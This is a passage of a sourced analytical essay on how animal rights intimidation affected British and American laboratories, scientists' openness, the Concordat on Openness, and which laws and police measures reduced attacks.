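Campaigners on both sides explained the decision to halt the Cambridge primate centre in ways that suited their own cause. Mark Matfield of the Research Defence Society, which was lobbying for tougher laws, blamed "orchestrated threats and intimidation" in the Science Media Centre's *Scientists respond to news of primate research centre turnaround*. Andrew Tyler of Animal Aid told The Independent, before the final decision, that lack of money would be a face-saving excuse. Nancy Rothwell, a Manchester physiologist who supported the centre, gave a more mixed explanation in *Halt on Cambridge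 primate centre*. She cited higher building costs, the cost of permanent security and the burden that continuing protests would put on the university and its neighbours, and called the decision "probably inevitable".

The planning record makes it likely that protest mattered a great deal. The council's only objection was public safety, so without the expected demonstrations the centre would probably have got permission years earlier and cost closer to its original price. But the council was also worried about lawful protests, and some demonstrators had caused huge traffic jams in the city. A lawful march that the police cannot safely manage beside a main road is a legitimate planning problem, and blocking a building through the planning system is different from frightening a scientist out of a career. The kind of threats SHAC had made famous must have influenced what the police expected and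 what the university thought it would have to spend on guards, but nobody can say by how much.

The choice of site made all this worse. Colin Blakemore, who ran the Medical Research Council, said the university should never have tried to build in such an exposed place, on the same road as HLS. He said activists would have presented a stand-alone centre as "a windowless temple of animal torture" (Fazackerley, 2004, *Primate centre 'was set to fail'*). The Wellcome Trust's director, Mark Walport, replied that it is easy to be clever in retrospect.

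It is less clear how much research Cambridge lost along with the building. University departments were already doing some primate work. Blakemore promised that the science would go on there or elsewhere, and the Wellcome Trust said it would keep funding primate research. The Trust returned the £24 million to its general funds.

### The Oxford laboratory

Oxford's new animal building is a clearer test. It already had planning permission in February 2004, when Times Higher Education's *Oxford to build animal facility* (2004) reported that the university was going ahead despite what had happened at Cambridge. Most of the planned research was on rodents. The university wanted to bring together animals it kept in several ageing buildings.

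The main contractor, Montpellier, pulled out that July after activists threatened its employees. According to the trade magazine Building, the activists also threatened to write to employees' neighbours and falsely claim that the employees had criminal records for sexual offences. Attackers smashed up building sites. The laboratory was three storeys high when work stopped.

Intimidation stopped the building of this laboratory by frightening builders, who had no stake in the science. Neither planning nor regulation explains the stoppage, and the university was not short of money for the project. It told reporters it was determined to finish, and by October 2005 it was planning a second phase, according to Times Higher Education's *Oxford moves on animal site* (2005).

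Work resumed on 30 November 2005 after 16 months. By then, the High Court had granted an injunction that month to protect academics and contractors, and the government had taken over the cost of security, according to BBC News' *See inside the Oxford animal lab*. The university had also found a new builder, which reportedly wanted a higher price and a promise of future work. Some workmen wore balaclavas on site so that protesters could not identify them.

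The laboratory opened on 11 November 2008, almost three years later than Oxford's original target of the end of 2005. The stoppage accounts for 16 months of that delay. The rest might be due to slower work behind heavy security or an optimistic first timetable. Dolgin's *Oxford opens animal lab* reported a price of £18 million on opening day, the same as the price reported while work was stopped. We can't work out what the attacks cost from that figure, because the government was paying for the guards.

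Oxford's scientists still had the old buildings in the meantime, and there are no reports that they abandoned any projects. The obvious difference from Cambridge is that the government carried the risk at Oxford. Ministers gave Cambridge permission to build but left it to find the extra money, and construction there had not begun. Giving up at Oxford would have meant abandoning a half-finished building, and the government paid so that it could be finished.

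### Students who may have stayed away

No one seems to have measured whether intimidation put students off animal research. The evidence consists of the opinions of worried people in senior positions. American Scientist quotes David Skorton, then president of Cornell University, who feared that attacks were scaring off researchers and students but admitted that the effect was hard to quantify. Skorton had led the University of Iowa when the ALF broke in there and circulated scientists' home addresses. Richard Bianco, a vice president at the University of Minnesota, where vandals did more than $2 million of damage in 1999, said that people "see this and don't want to go into science". Neither offered figures. Leventhal's informed guess was that publicity about his own case would keep sensible graduate students away from his kind of work.

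Robert Dennis, who worked on hybrids of animal tissue and machines at the University of Michigan, warned student applicants on a web page that they would "constantly be at risk from extremist groups and individuals" and said he had received many threatening messages. Some people who read that must have applied elsewhere, which would be a loss to his laboratory but not necessarily to the field.

Activists also targeted students. In 2011 the American group Negotiation Is Over (NIO) called them the "soft bellied target" of animal research, because they would be easier to frighten than professors. Speaking of Research's *A New Low at NIO* (2011) conceded that the group might claim one victory, but argued that it had made other students more determined. It cited Oxford, where students founded Pro-Test, a movement in support of animal research, after the ALF declared them "legitimate targets" in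 the winter of 2005. This is good evidence that threats can provoke resistance, but poor evidence about recruitment, because any students who changed subject would not have been visible in the way the marchers were. Speaking of Research also exists to encourage scientists to stand up to extremists, so it has a reason to prefer the more hopeful account.

To test whether attacks by activists deterred people from entering animal research, a study would need to compare applications to the attacked laboratories before and after the attacks with applications in the same subjects at universities that activists had left alone. Universities presumably had such records. Organisations have instead collected testimony from people already in the field. The Society for Neuroscience has run an anonymous survey, *Animals in Research Harassment Testimony*, to pass researchers' experiences on to officials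 at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. The survey can document harassment, but it can't reach anyone who stayed out of the field.

The *Nature* poll comes closest to showing whether intimidation kept people from entering animal research. It included 291 biologists who did not work with animals, and they mentioned their conscience far more often than they mentioned activists. We should therefore be cautious about blaming fear whenever a student avoids animal research, since many simply don't want to do it.

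### Did primate research shrink or move abroad?

In December 2006 a working group led by the Oxford scientist David Weatherall reported on the use of primates in British research. It recommended that funders and regulators urgently examine fears that costs and harassment were forcing scientists and companies to take primate work overseas. In its response, the Royal Society (2007), one of the four bodies that had set up the group, condemned harassment and promised to support efforts against it, but did not promise to find out whether primate work was moving overseas.

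Four years later a panel led by the Cambridge biologist Patrick Bateson was still asking for the same thing. In the Wellcome Trust's *Review of Research Using Non-Human Primates*, the panel wrote that British researchers who used primates faced "an unacceptable level of personal risk", and that people increasingly saw the risks and high costs as barriers to working in the country. It also complained about administrative burdens. So the two expert reviews that took the worry most seriously treated harassment as one of several causes, and neither counted any projects that had moved.

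Opponents of primate research didn't trust these reviews. Animal Aid's *Whitewash! Vivisectionists support primate research* (2006) called the Weatherall report a sham because its four sponsors had all publicly supported primate research and Weatherall had experimented on animals. These ties are a fair reason to be wary of the claim that primate research was essential. They matter less for the claim that researchers felt at risk, which was believable after the attacks of the previous decade.

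The remaining evidence is anecdotal. A psychologist who advised the British Psychological Society on primate welfare told The Psychologist that some researchers said colleagues were doing monkey experiments in Asia because they felt unable to do them in Europe. This account is second-hand, and regulation or expense could explain why they felt unable as easily as fear could.

Even good figures on primate experiments would not show whether intimidation reduced their number, because there are other reasons to expect a decline. A primate researcher told The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, that genetic techniques had produced mouse and fruit fly versions of countless diseases and pushed primate work to the side. From 2004, the main British funders sent every grant application involving primates for an extra review of animal welfare. The Bateson panel also found no clear scientific, medical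 or social benefit from about 9% of the programmes it examined, which gives funders good reason to be more selective. The field was also so small that a few decisions in a few laboratories could sharply raise or lower the national total. The Medical Research Council spent an average of 0.43% of its research budget on primate work, and the Wellcome Trust 0.16%.

Pressure on transport companies may have limited British research more than attacks on individual scientists did, because it affected laboratories that activists had never visited. According to Times Higher Education's *Why animal researchers are ending their silence*, activists had shifted their pressure to the firms that brought laboratory animals into the country. In 2012 the ferry company Stena Line stopped carrying them, which closed the last commercial sea route. British Airways also refused, so researchers had to rely on a few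 foreign airlines. When the science minister, David Willetts, asked the British companies why, they said that most people opposed animal research and hardly anyone defended it, which sounds more like ordinary commercial caution than fear.

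## Did intimidation make animal researchers more secretive?

The transport companies had grounds for telling David Willetts that hardly anyone defended animal research. After a letter-bomb campaign in the early 1990s, British universities routinely refused to confirm that they had animal houses, according to Times Higher Education. Press offices cut every mention of animals from announcements of medical advances. Charities with high-street shops, where volunteers would have faced any protest, did not tell donors that some of their money paid for animal experiments.

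Fear discouraged both scientists and their employers from discussing animal experiments in public. *Scare tactics silence science* (Fazackerley, 2004) reported that Nancy Rothwell wanted to give much of a £50,000 prize she had won to the researcher under 40 who had done most to discuss the subject publicly, but had yet to find a suitable candidate. Mark Matfield of the Research Defence Society said that many young scientists had small children and were very nervous. But Simon Festing of the Association of Medical Research Charities often met researchers who were willing to speak but were stopped by their universities, either for security reasons or because the universities had no plan for handling the subject. Colin Blakemore found it hard to blame the universities, since protecting an average department properly could cost millions of pounds a year.

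Drug companies did better because senior managers supported the idea. One company's staff gave up to 50 or 60 school talks a year. Even so, the AstraZeneca vet who described these talks to Fazackerley appeared under a false name.

Secrecy also led institutions to make false statements. In *On their own*, Giles (2006) described phoning Oxford University's press office around 2004 to ask about its new animal laboratory. A press officer denied that any plans existed, although builders were already on the site and the university's newsletter had mentioned the project. On a second call, the same officer said that Oxford did no primate research, though Giles had seen primates in its laboratories. The officer eventually admitted to both the plans and the primate research, which would have confirmed suspicions that the university was hiding something.

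Wendy Jarrett, chief executive of Understanding Animal Research, said that for many years opponents of animal research had supplied the only information or images the public could find, according to The Scientist's *More Openness on Lab Animals*. Secrecy may also have held back animal welfare. Dominic Wells of the Royal Veterinary College told Times Higher Education that welfare standards were rising because scientists who no longer feared attack could discuss their methods and so spread good practice.

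### What scientists told Nature about speaking freely

In 2006 *Nature* invited registered readers in the biomedical sciences to answer an anonymous online poll, and 1,682 did so in four days. The journal described the poll as a snapshot, not a rigorous study, and published the full results in *Scientists' attitudes to animal research*. The January 2011 poll repeated several of the questions, with some changes.

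| Answer | 2006 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| It is hard to voice a nuanced opinion | 1,130 of 1,598 (71%) | 711 of 980 (73%) |
| My institution encourages me not to talk to the public | 91 of 837 (11%) | 70 of 980 (7%) |
| My institution has shown no preference | 504 of 837 (60%) | 374 of 980 (38%) |
| I have had no opportunity to discuss research with the public | 516 of 837 (62%) | 450 of 980 (46%) |
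| I had the opportunity and chose not to | 40 of 837 (5%) | 45 of 980 (5%) |
| I can freely discuss ethical concerns with peers or superiors | 791 of 843 (94%) | 641 of 689 (93%) |

The figures on nuance are almost identical, but they come from different questions. In 2006 *Nature* asked whether the animal rights movement made it difficult to support most research while having reservations about some of it. In 2011 it asked about "polarized views", which could just as well be the views of colleagues, so the 73% doesn't measure how many scientists feared activists. Among Cressey's British respondents, 56 of 66 agreed, the highest share of any region.

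Some scientists blamed their own side. A neuroscientist quoted in *Scientists share thoughts on animal research* (Ainsworth, 2006) thought the scientific community did more than the animal rights movement to make nuance difficult, because it was unwilling to ask itself hard questions. In LabLit's *An anonymous researcher on animal experimentation*, a British researcher complained that scientists felt obliged to say they were curing cancer and never that they were curious about what a part of the brain does. The researcher said activism had pushed people into posing as tortured souls who could not sleep at night. Scientists who turn against animal testing can also be excluded. *Tainted scientists* (Dancey-Downs, 2024) reported that conference organisers threw out Lisa Jones-Engel hours before a keynote speech, after learning that she had taken a job with PETA.

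The fall from 11% to 7% in institutional discouragement may only reflect a change in who was asked. In 2006, *Nature* put the question only to people who experimented on animals, but in 2011 it asked all respondents. If all 70 people who reported discouragement in 2011 were animal researchers, the comparable figure would be 10%, almost the same as before.

Very few people said they had turned down a chance to talk to the public. Far more said they had never had one, though universities that keep scientists away from journalists also prevent them from having that chance. Nearly all animal researchers felt able to raise ethical doubts at work. They shared such doubts with colleagues, but the public seldom heard them.

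Scientists feared social and professional harm as well as violence. In *Animal Research Scientists Have Avoided the Public Eye*, van Paridon and Chain interviewed young researchers in Germany and Belgium who worried about losing friends or having their careers ruined. One cause was the case of Nikos Logothetis, a neuroscientist at a Max Planck Institute in Germany. In 2014 activists released undercover video and alleged that staff there had waited too long to put sick animals down. The authorities investigated, and Logothetis worked under restrictions until the case was dropped. He later moved to China, citing a lack of support from his institution and the public. Better policing would not have helped here, since an undercover film can be lawful and accurate, and the public has an interest in seeing one that is.

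### Pro-Test

In January 2006 Laurie Pycroft, a 16-year-old passing through Oxford, saw a demonstration against the university's new laboratory. Pycroft made a sign in favour of building it and stood beside the protesters. Several Oxford students offered to help organise a march, which they called Pro-Test.

The Pro-Test march took place on 25 February 2006, seven months after arsonists caused about £500,000 of damage to a student boathouse. Understanding Animal Research's *Pro-Test 10 Year Anniversary* (2016) puts the turnout at nearly 1,000, compared with just over 200 at a rival animal rights march that day. Tom Holder, one of the student organisers, remembered a smaller ratio of about three to one. He said more scientists joined a second rally four months later because they had got over their fear, and that there was "safety in numbers".

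Oxford University's security staff advised students not to attend the march, and officials e-mailed the organisers and scientists involved to remind them of the dangers and tell them they could still pull out. Several researchers thought this was meant to undermine the march, and Giles agreed after reading the e-mail. The chancellor, Chris Patten, attended briefly but did not speak. The press office said the university had no "mechanism" for deciding whether to support the demonstration. By then, however, the same office was answering hundreds of calls a week about the laboratory and training scientists who wanted to talk to reporters.

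*Don't be cowed over vital work that saves lives* (Pycroft, 2006) argued that universities had treated animal research as a "guilty secret". Tipu Aziz, a neurosurgeon who had used primates to study Parkinson's disease, told The Independent that the march was the end of animal rights terrorism in Britain. That was premature, as a campaign with British members carried out the attacks on Novartis's chief executive in 2009. Holder makes the more modest claim that the marches helped convince ministers and police to take extremism seriously, but Parliament had already passed its new law in 2005.

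### The Concordat on Openness

Holder later founded Speaking of Research and helped organise a similar demonstration at UCLA in 2009. British institutions took longer to change. Jarrett recalled spending six months, around 2004, negotiating permission for the BBC to film in one animal facility, even after offering the facility full editorial control.

A loss of public support finally moved them. An Ipsos MORI poll found that the share of Britons who supported using animals in medical research fell from 76% in 2010 to 66% in 2012. The transport companies' answer to Willetts came at about the same time. Fiona Fox of the Science Media Centre, which helps journalists find scientists to interview, worked with Understanding Animal Research to plan a joint declaration. About 40 organisations signed a first pledge in October 2012, and 72 signed the finished Concordat on Openness on Animal Research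 on 14 May 2014, according to Understanding Animal Research's *Concordat on Openness on Animal Research launched today* (2014).

Signatories promise to be clear about when, how and why they use animals, to improve their communication with the media and the public, to create opportunities for people to learn about the research, and to report every year on what they have done. The code is voluntary, but each organisation that signs must at least publish its own statement explaining its position on animal research, make that statement easy to find, and complete an annual survey.

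At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Openness in Communication* (2024), Jarrett said that many institutions had been afraid to be the only one speaking. The organisers therefore made the agreement public only after enough members had informally committed. The City firms that dropped HLS one after another had faced the same problem and never found a way to act together.

The *Concordat on Openness on Animal Research in the UK Annual Report 2025* (Hobson and Cruddace, 2025) covers the year to May 2025. All 129 signatories that had to report did so, and 83 of them carry out animal research themselves. Most (116) publish more than the required statement. Forty-nine publish how severe their procedures actually were, 20 publish the minutes of their animal welfare and ethics committees, and 19 show pictures or film of animals that a procedure has clearly harmed, such as mice with visible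 tumours. During the year, 57 let outside visitors into their animal facilities, and six let in journalists.

Progress on some measures has levelled off. In September 2024, 69 organisations took part in a campaign to publish their own animal numbers for the previous year. The University of Manchester's *Ten organisations carried out half of all animal research in Great Britain* also gives 69 for the 2025 figures.

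Other countries have copied the idea. Spain was first, in 2016, and now has the largest agreement, with 170 institutions, according to *Spanish animal research transparency continues to strengthen* by the European Animal Research Association (EARA), which promotes these agreements. Eighteen Canadian organisations signed one in June 2026.

The United States moved more slowly. In 2018, 592 members of the scientific community published a letter asking research institutions to be open about animal studies (Yeager, *US Scientists' Letter Calls for Transparency in Animal Research*). The US Animal Research Openness Initiative then offered institutions training and a place to share their experience. On 11 November 2025, Charles River, a large supplier of laboratory animals and testing, and at least ten institutions signed a national agreement, according to Charles River's *Advancing Animal Welfare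 and Transparency*. The agreement is voluntary, like the British one. FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, joined in January 2026.

### Is the Concordat public relations?

Animal protection groups rejected the Concordat as soon as it appeared. The British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection (BUAV) called it "propaganda not transparency", and NAVS and Animal Aid both called it a ploy. Magee (2014), in *Openness is more than just a PR exercise*, quoted all three and answered them on behalf of Understanding Animal Research. Magee argued that critics should judge the signatories by what they did next, and that nobody was better placed than researchers to explain their own work.

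The critics have a good case on motive. Jarrett called transparency the key to raising public support, and the first of the Concordat's three official aims is to support confidence and trust in the life sciences. Understanding Animal Research manages the scheme and writes its annual report, relying mostly on what members say about themselves, although it does check their websites. Hobson and Cruddace acknowledge that many signatories still find it difficult to comment critically on the limits of animal experiments, which is what opponents would most want to read about. In 2025 the signatories reviewed the Concordat and decided against new mandatory requirements because these might put members off.

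A wish to persuade people doesn't make the information false, though. A university that publishes severity figures gives its opponents material they would once have had to obtain by infiltration. But the university chooses what to publish. In April 2013, while institutions were still negotiating the Concordat, *The Sunday Times* reported that BUAV, after an undercover investigation, had alleged poor surgery and inadequate pain relief at Imperial College London. Imperial commissioned an independent review, which did not examine the specific claims but made 33 recommendations, and the university accepted all of them. A voluntary web page would probably not have had the same result.

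BUAV's Michelle Thew called on signatories to show they were sincere by supporting the removal of Section 24 of the 1986 Act (Else, *Animal testing agreement aims at more transparency*). This section, known as the secrecy clause, stopped the government from releasing most of what it knew about animal experiments. The government was then consulting on changing the clause, and Magee said the research sector wanted reform too.

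*Open Transparent Communication about Animals in Laboratories* (Carbone, 2021) makes the most useful criticism, partly because Carbone is a former laboratory animal veterinarian. Carbone accepts that no institution can disclose everything and asks who decides what to leave out. A website or press release lets the laboratory decide. Carbone would rather have laboratories invite animal welfare advocates in, answer the questions that matter to them and give them seats on ethics committees. Carbone had also asked 20 private American universities, as an outsider, how many mice and rats they used, and five answered. American law does not require them to publish that figure.

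### Was openness safe, or had the danger already passed?

Jarrett told the National Academies workshop that signing the Concordat had not harmed signatories and that organisations outside it were now more likely to be targeted. The second claim is weak evidence that signing protects institutions, because more than 90% of British institutions that do animal research have signed, and the few that have not may attract campaigns for other reasons, such as the species they use.

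The bigger problem is that intimidation seems to have declined before institutions opened up. Parliament passed its law in 2005, and between 2006 and 2009 the courts convicted what Holder called a "huge number" of extremists. In the 2011 poll, 25 of the 66 British respondents thought activity against researchers had fallen over the previous five years, and 13 thought it had risen. The first openness pledge came almost two years after the poll. Times Higher Education reported in 2014 that there had been no recorded violent incidents for several years, so it was already a quiet period when Leicester and Cardiff universities opened up and "nothing dire resulted". Magee wrote that the sector became keen to reform the secrecy law as the threat of violence lifted, and Carbone suggests that the 2005 law may have made the Concordat possible.

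The American record is also evidence against the idea that openness ended the attacks, because violence there had almost stopped by 2015, a decade before the national openness agreement.

It is harder to say whether speaking out was dangerous while the attacks continued. In 2004 Matfield said that many scientists who had commented once or twice had not been targeted, and two years later Blakemore told Ainsworth that "the people who speak out don't suffer for doing so". Blakemore himself had been targeted for years, including with a parcel bomb and threats to kidnap his children, but he began speaking publicly only after the attacks had started. Speaking of Research's *AR Extremism* makes a similar argument and adds that targets who keep quiet rarely escape.

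All three wanted more scientists to speak, and none offered a count. People who volunteer to talk to journalists may also do less controversial work. At least one case points the other way. Edythe London defended animal research in the *Los Angeles Times* after the flood at her home, and a few months later someone tried to firebomb the house. She was already a target, so the article may have made no difference, but it evidently did not protect her.

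Two Americans told the National Academies workshop that silence had made the harassment worse. In 2017 PETA organised a rally against Christine Lattin, who was studying at Yale how wild birds respond to captivity. Yale advised her to ignore the harassment, and it grew. Lattin then began talking to reporters and writing about her work, and later, at Louisiana State University, added plain-language answers to common questions to her website. She says the harassment is now much less threatening and credits her openness. She had also changed jobs, and campaigns often fade, so openness may be only part of the reason.

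The other case is the Oregon National Primate Research Center. Activists infiltrated it in 2000, and large protests and personal harassment followed. Its managers at first said little, then hired someone to communicate about animal research and gave more tours to the press and public. When activists infiltrated the center again a few years later, the coverage was more balanced and the story soon faded, according to Jim Newman, its former media director. This is decent evidence that openness helps an institution survive a scandal, but weaker evidence that it prevents threats.

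The current rise in activism may be the Concordat's best test. Hobson and Cruddace write that it has not affected most signatories' work on openness, and that members complain more about lack of time and money. Some have still asked for guidance on communicating while activism is increasing. Rising activism is not the same as rising crime, so this test is much milder than the one British scientists would have faced in 2001.

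No one appears to have compared attacks on open and secretive institutions over the same years, and Carbone noted in 2021 that empirical studies of the openness agreements were lacking. Most likely, policing reduced the risk, institutions then dared to be more open, and their openness did not bring the attacks back. Max Headley, a Bristol physiologist left with permanent tinnitus by a bomb in 1990, feared that the lull would not last unless openness kept the public on the scientists' side, because "the greatest deterrent to terrorists is public opprobrium".

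### The work and the person

A university that publishes how many monkeys it uses takes a different risk from a scientist who is publicly linked to those monkeys by name and home town. The difference grew as universities improved their security. In 2014 FASEB found that extremists had moved from attacking universities to attacking individuals, business partners and investors, according to Grens's *Shift in Animal Research-Related Attacks*. FASEB advised researchers to limit the personal information that anyone could find about them and to explain the benefits of their work to local people.

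While the Oregon primate center was opening up to the public, the university that ran it persuaded the state legislature to let it remove certain personal details of staff who worked with animals from the records it released. The university still disclosed how it treated the animals and conducted the research. In Britain, the two sides came close to agreeing on similar protections. Magee wanted any reform of the secrecy clause to protect researchers' identities and intellectual property, and said that BUAV took a similar position.

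Many institutions do name staff in their publicity. Forty of the signatories that do animal research publish pictures of or information about the people who care for the animals, and the University of Manchester names staff in news about its animal unit. Lattin thinks hiding is often pointless, since the public can already find out a lot about a scientist's work.

Elias Adriaenssens, a doctoral student in Antwerp, took his name off a newspaper article that he and several colleagues wrote in 2016 in response to an undercover video from another Belgian university. As publication approached, he worried that extremists would learn who he was, and that neighbours who saw him in the supermarket would think him cruel. His colleagues published it without his name.

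## Which British laws and police measures reduced the attacks?

Home visits fell by 92% between 2003 and 2006. The drug industry gave much of the credit to the Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005, but most of the fall happened before the Act's offences specific to animal research took effect on 1 July 2005. Injunctions and a jump in arrests came earlier and fit the timing better. The Act is more likely to have helped laboratories' suppliers, who were still giving in to campaigners in large numbers that year.

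### The industry's figures

The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), the drug companies' trade body, compiled most of these counts. The last column shows companies and other organisations that ended their links with animal research under pressure.

| Year | Home visits | Cases of property damage | Organisations that gave in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 135 | no figure | no figure |
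| 2003 | 259 | no figure | no figure |
| 2004 | 179 | 177 | no figure |
| 2005 | 50 or 57 | 85 or 86 | 103 |
| 2006 | 20 | 50 | 39 |

Sources differ slightly on the number of home visits in 2005, but the difference doesn't affect the trend. The Pharma Letter's *Sharp drop in UK animal extremist attacks* (2007) gives 57, and a policy officer at the Research Defence Society gave 50 in *Containing animal rights extremism*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI.

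It is less clear what the ABPI counted as a home visit. Millar (2006), in *Animal rights attacks on pharmaceutical staff in sharp decline*, describes attacks, usually in the middle of the night, in which the attackers caused damage and left threatening messages, while The Pharma Letter describes crowds of demonstrators outside a house. Anton Setchell, who led the national police response, told Mills that there were 40 to 60 home visits a month in 2004, but the ABPI's figures work out at about 15. Setchell may have included universities, farms and other targets outside the drug industry, or remembered the worst months.

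### Injunctions

The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 lets victims of harassment ask a civil court for an injunction. According to Understanding Animal Research's *Law, injunctions and policing*, injunctions against animal rights campaigners typically limited where, when and for how long people could protest, and set up exclusion zones around laboratories and private houses. They also banned protesters from following staff, photographing them or their cars, and sending them abusive letters. Breaking an injunction was a crime that could lead to prison, so the police could act on behaviour that would otherwise have been hard to prosecute.

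The 1997 Act dealt with repeated harassment, but a campaign could harass fifty employees once each. CMS Law-Now's *New protection for businesses from animal rights extremists* (2005) explained that this made it difficult to get an injunction, and that the process could be slow and expensive anyway. Section 125 of the 2005 Act changed the law so that it also covers harassing two people once each, if the aim is to stop somebody from doing something lawful. It isn't limited to animal research, so the staff of a British AI company could already rely on it.

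The Research Defence Society's article called injunctions very effective, both at laboratories and outside homes. In RUSI's *Best-laid plans*, a security consultant wrote that injunctions and the seizure of assets had caused hardliners real difficulty without restricting lawful protest. Neither author offered a comparison. The best evidence is still Mills's finding that attackers switched targets during 2004, which suggests that injunctions protected those who had them and left others more exposed.

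Oxford University's injunction covered academics and contractors, but by January 2006 activists were targeting the charities that funded its research. Times Higher Education's *UK terror tourists hit Europe's animal labs* (2006) reported that Oxford was taking legal advice on extending the injunction to groups it did not cover.

### Addresses and protests at homes

Company law used to require directors' home addresses to appear on a public register, where campaigners could look them up. From 2002, directors at serious risk of violence or intimidation could apply to keep their home address off the register and give another one for official post. Since 2009 every director has been able to withhold their home address in this way without showing any risk. The 2002 scheme did not remove addresses from documents already on file, so it was little help to directors whom activists had already found.

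The Criminal Justice and Police Act 2001 also allowed police to order protesters away from someone's home if their presence was likely to cause harassment or distress. Sections 126 and 127 of the 2005 Act made harassing people in their homes a specific offence and strengthened the power to keep protesters away.

Home visits nearly doubled between 2001 and 2003, so the early measures were not enough. An officer had to be present to give the order, so it worked against a picket but not against someone who poured paint stripper on a car at 3 a.m. In May 2004 the Home Office minister Caroline Flint told Parliament that recent legislation had strengthened police powers over intimidating protests and office occupations, and that the government was considering further powers to deal with protests outside homes (Hansard, 2004).

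### A national police effort

The government acted in 2004 mainly because it feared losing an industry. The heads of the large Japanese drug companies in Britain had complained about attacks on their staff, and other companies threatened to leave. Setchell told Mills that four or five Japanese companies left.

Early that year, police chiefs set up the National Extremism Tactical Coordination Unit (NETCU) in Cambridgeshire, where HLS had its main site. It advised police forces and companies. Understanding Animal Research dates the unit to 2001, but Mills served in one of the national police units, and Flint's description of a unit that had "recently" started supports the later date. In July 2004 Setchell became the first national coordinator for domestic extremism, the police term for crime committed for a political cause, excluding international terrorism.

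The government approved Setchell's plan in December 2004 and funded it with £10 million a year. Setchell used £2 million of this to create a team of detectives to link crimes across police boundaries, and local forces could bid for the other £8 million. The Crown Prosecution Service trained a network of prosecutors, who asked victims for statements so that judges would understand how the crimes had affected them.

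The new system started awkwardly because another national unit held the intelligence on extremist groups and refused to share it with detectives outside Special Branch, the part of the police that dealt with political crime. Setchell did not take charge of that unit until 2006. Home visits fell steeply before then, so the unit's intelligence cannot have been essential to the early decline.

The clearest sign of a change in policing is the rise in arrests. Flint reported that police had arrested 117 animal rights activists in the first four months of 2004, compared with 15 in the same months of 2003. Attacks had not risen with arrests, since the ABPI's figures imply about 22 home visits a month in 2003 and about 18 a month in the first half of 2004. The arrests also came before Setchell's appointment and the £10 million, so local forces, and perhaps the new advisory unit, deserve much of the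 credit for them. However, the Home Office could not say how many activists the courts had convicted.

### What the 2005 Act made illegal

Sections 145 to 149 of the *Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005* addressed secondary targeting directly. Section 145 makes it an offence to commit or threaten a crime, or a tort that causes loss or damage, intending to harm an animal research organisation, if the act or threat is meant or likely to make someone break, end or refuse a contract. A tort is a civil wrong, such as trespass, for which the victim can sue. Someone who smashes a courier's window to make the firm stop delivering to a laboratory therefore commits a more serious offence than ordinary vandalism.

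Section 145 also makes an exception for persuading a company to break a contract, even though this can be a tort. A campaigner can still write to a bank and ask it to drop a laboratory.

Section 146 makes it illegal to threaten people because of their connection with an animal research organisation. It covers employees, students, landlords, investors, customers and suppliers. It also covers suppliers' own suppliers, the friends and relatives of all these people, and businesses that serve laboratory staff. Parliament evidently had campaigns like the one at Newchurch in mind.

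Both offences carry up to five years in prison. Strikes and other trade disputes are exempt, and a prosecution requires the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the Crown Prosecution Service.

### Did the 2005 Act cause the fall?

Millar's article allows a rough test because it compares the first six months of three successive years. There were 15 home visits in the first half of 2006, less than half the number in the same period of 2005 and 14% of the number in the same period of 2004. That implies about 107 visits in the first half of 2004 and somewhat over 30 a year later.

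The new offences were not in force in the first half of 2005. The Research Defence Society's article says that the Act took effect on 1 January 2006, but the statute gives 1 July 2005 for sections 145 to 149. The article also reports that police made the first arrests under the Act in August 2005. Home visits had therefore fallen by about 70% before the new offences came into force. Even if all 57 of the home visits in 2005 had happened before July, the fall from 107 would still have been almost half.

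The Research Defence Society's article suggests that activists may have held back in anticipation of the law, which received royal assent on 7 April 2005. This might explain part of the fall in the spring of 2005. It is less convincing for the earlier drop in home visits, from 259 in 2003 to 179 in 2004, because Flint was still talking about possible new powers in May 2004.

The Act fits the figures on suppliers better. SHAC claimed that 100 suppliers dropped HLS in 2004, and the ABPI counted 103 organisations giving in to pressure in 2005, although home visits fell by two-thirds that year. In 2006, the first full year of the new offences, the number fell to 39. Section 145 dealt with this kind of pressure and gave small firms reason to believe that the police would take their cases seriously. The comparison is crude because SHAC was boasting and counted only companies that had left HLS.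 Suppliers may also have taken a year to notice that the attacks were declining.

Few people were prosecuted for these offences. The Independent's *Collapse in support for animal rights extremist attacks* describes Mark Taylor as the first person arrested under the legislation. In early 2007 he was facing up to five years in prison for attacks on HLS. The first contested trial under section 145 began in January 2008, and its only conviction at trial was overturned on appeal. If the Act reduced attacks, it did so mostly by deterring people who never went to court.

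### Other explanations

Scientists and police told The Independent that attacks fell because at least four dangerous activists had been jailed in the previous year and because of the new law. Few extremists were active in Britain, at most 40 to 50 according to the Research Defence Society's article and 30 to 40 according to the security consultant. One prisoner, John Ablewhite, had taken part in so many of the Newchurch attacks that those attacks noticeably affected the annual totals. But the main sentences came in 2006, after most of the fall, so they can explain the earlier drop only if the offenders were already in custody or lying low before trial.

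Public revulsion at the grave robbery in the Newchurch campaign fits the dates better. The robbery took place in October 2004, a few months before the steepest fall, and some activists told The Independent that it had forced a change of tactics. Colin Blakemore thought it might have been "a turning point". But home visits had started to fall before the robbery, so revulsion cannot be the whole explanation. The limits that activists set on violence cannot fully explain the fall either, because they allowed tactics like home visits.

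Some attacks may have stopped because campaigns succeeded. The closure of the guinea pig farm removed a frequent target, and the departure of Japanese companies removed others. Nobody seems to have worked out how much of the fall in attacks this explains.

Some of the violence may have moved abroad. Times Higher Education reported figures for 2005 of 83 serious attacks in Britain, 55 in Sweden, 21 in the Netherlands, 18 in Italy, 14 in Switzerland and 12 each in Germany and Spain. Philip Wright of the ABPI said that attacks were "definitely" moving to mainland Europe, and Simon Festing, by then at the Research Defence Society, said that extremists were having a hard time in Britain and going elsewhere.

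The article gave no figures for 2004, so readers cannot check how much attacks had increased. Swedish activists could also have copied British methods without anyone travelling between the countries. Mills has slightly better evidence for the period after May 2007. A security manager at a financial company passed on a colleague's research, in which French police reported a significant increase since the British arrests and thought that travelling British activists had started some of it. This evidence is third-hand, but it links the increase in France to the British arrests.

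The timing suggests that arrests and injunctions were the most likely early causes of the fall in British attacks, and that the grave theft added to the effect. The 2005 Act probably made the fall last and gave suppliers more confidence. Because all these things happened within about two years, the figures can't show exactly how much each contributed.

### The raids of 2007 and the blackmail trial

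There were still enough crimes after 2006 to worry the police. In May 2007 they raided the people who ran SHAC, treating the campaign as a single conspiracy instead of prosecuting individual vandals.

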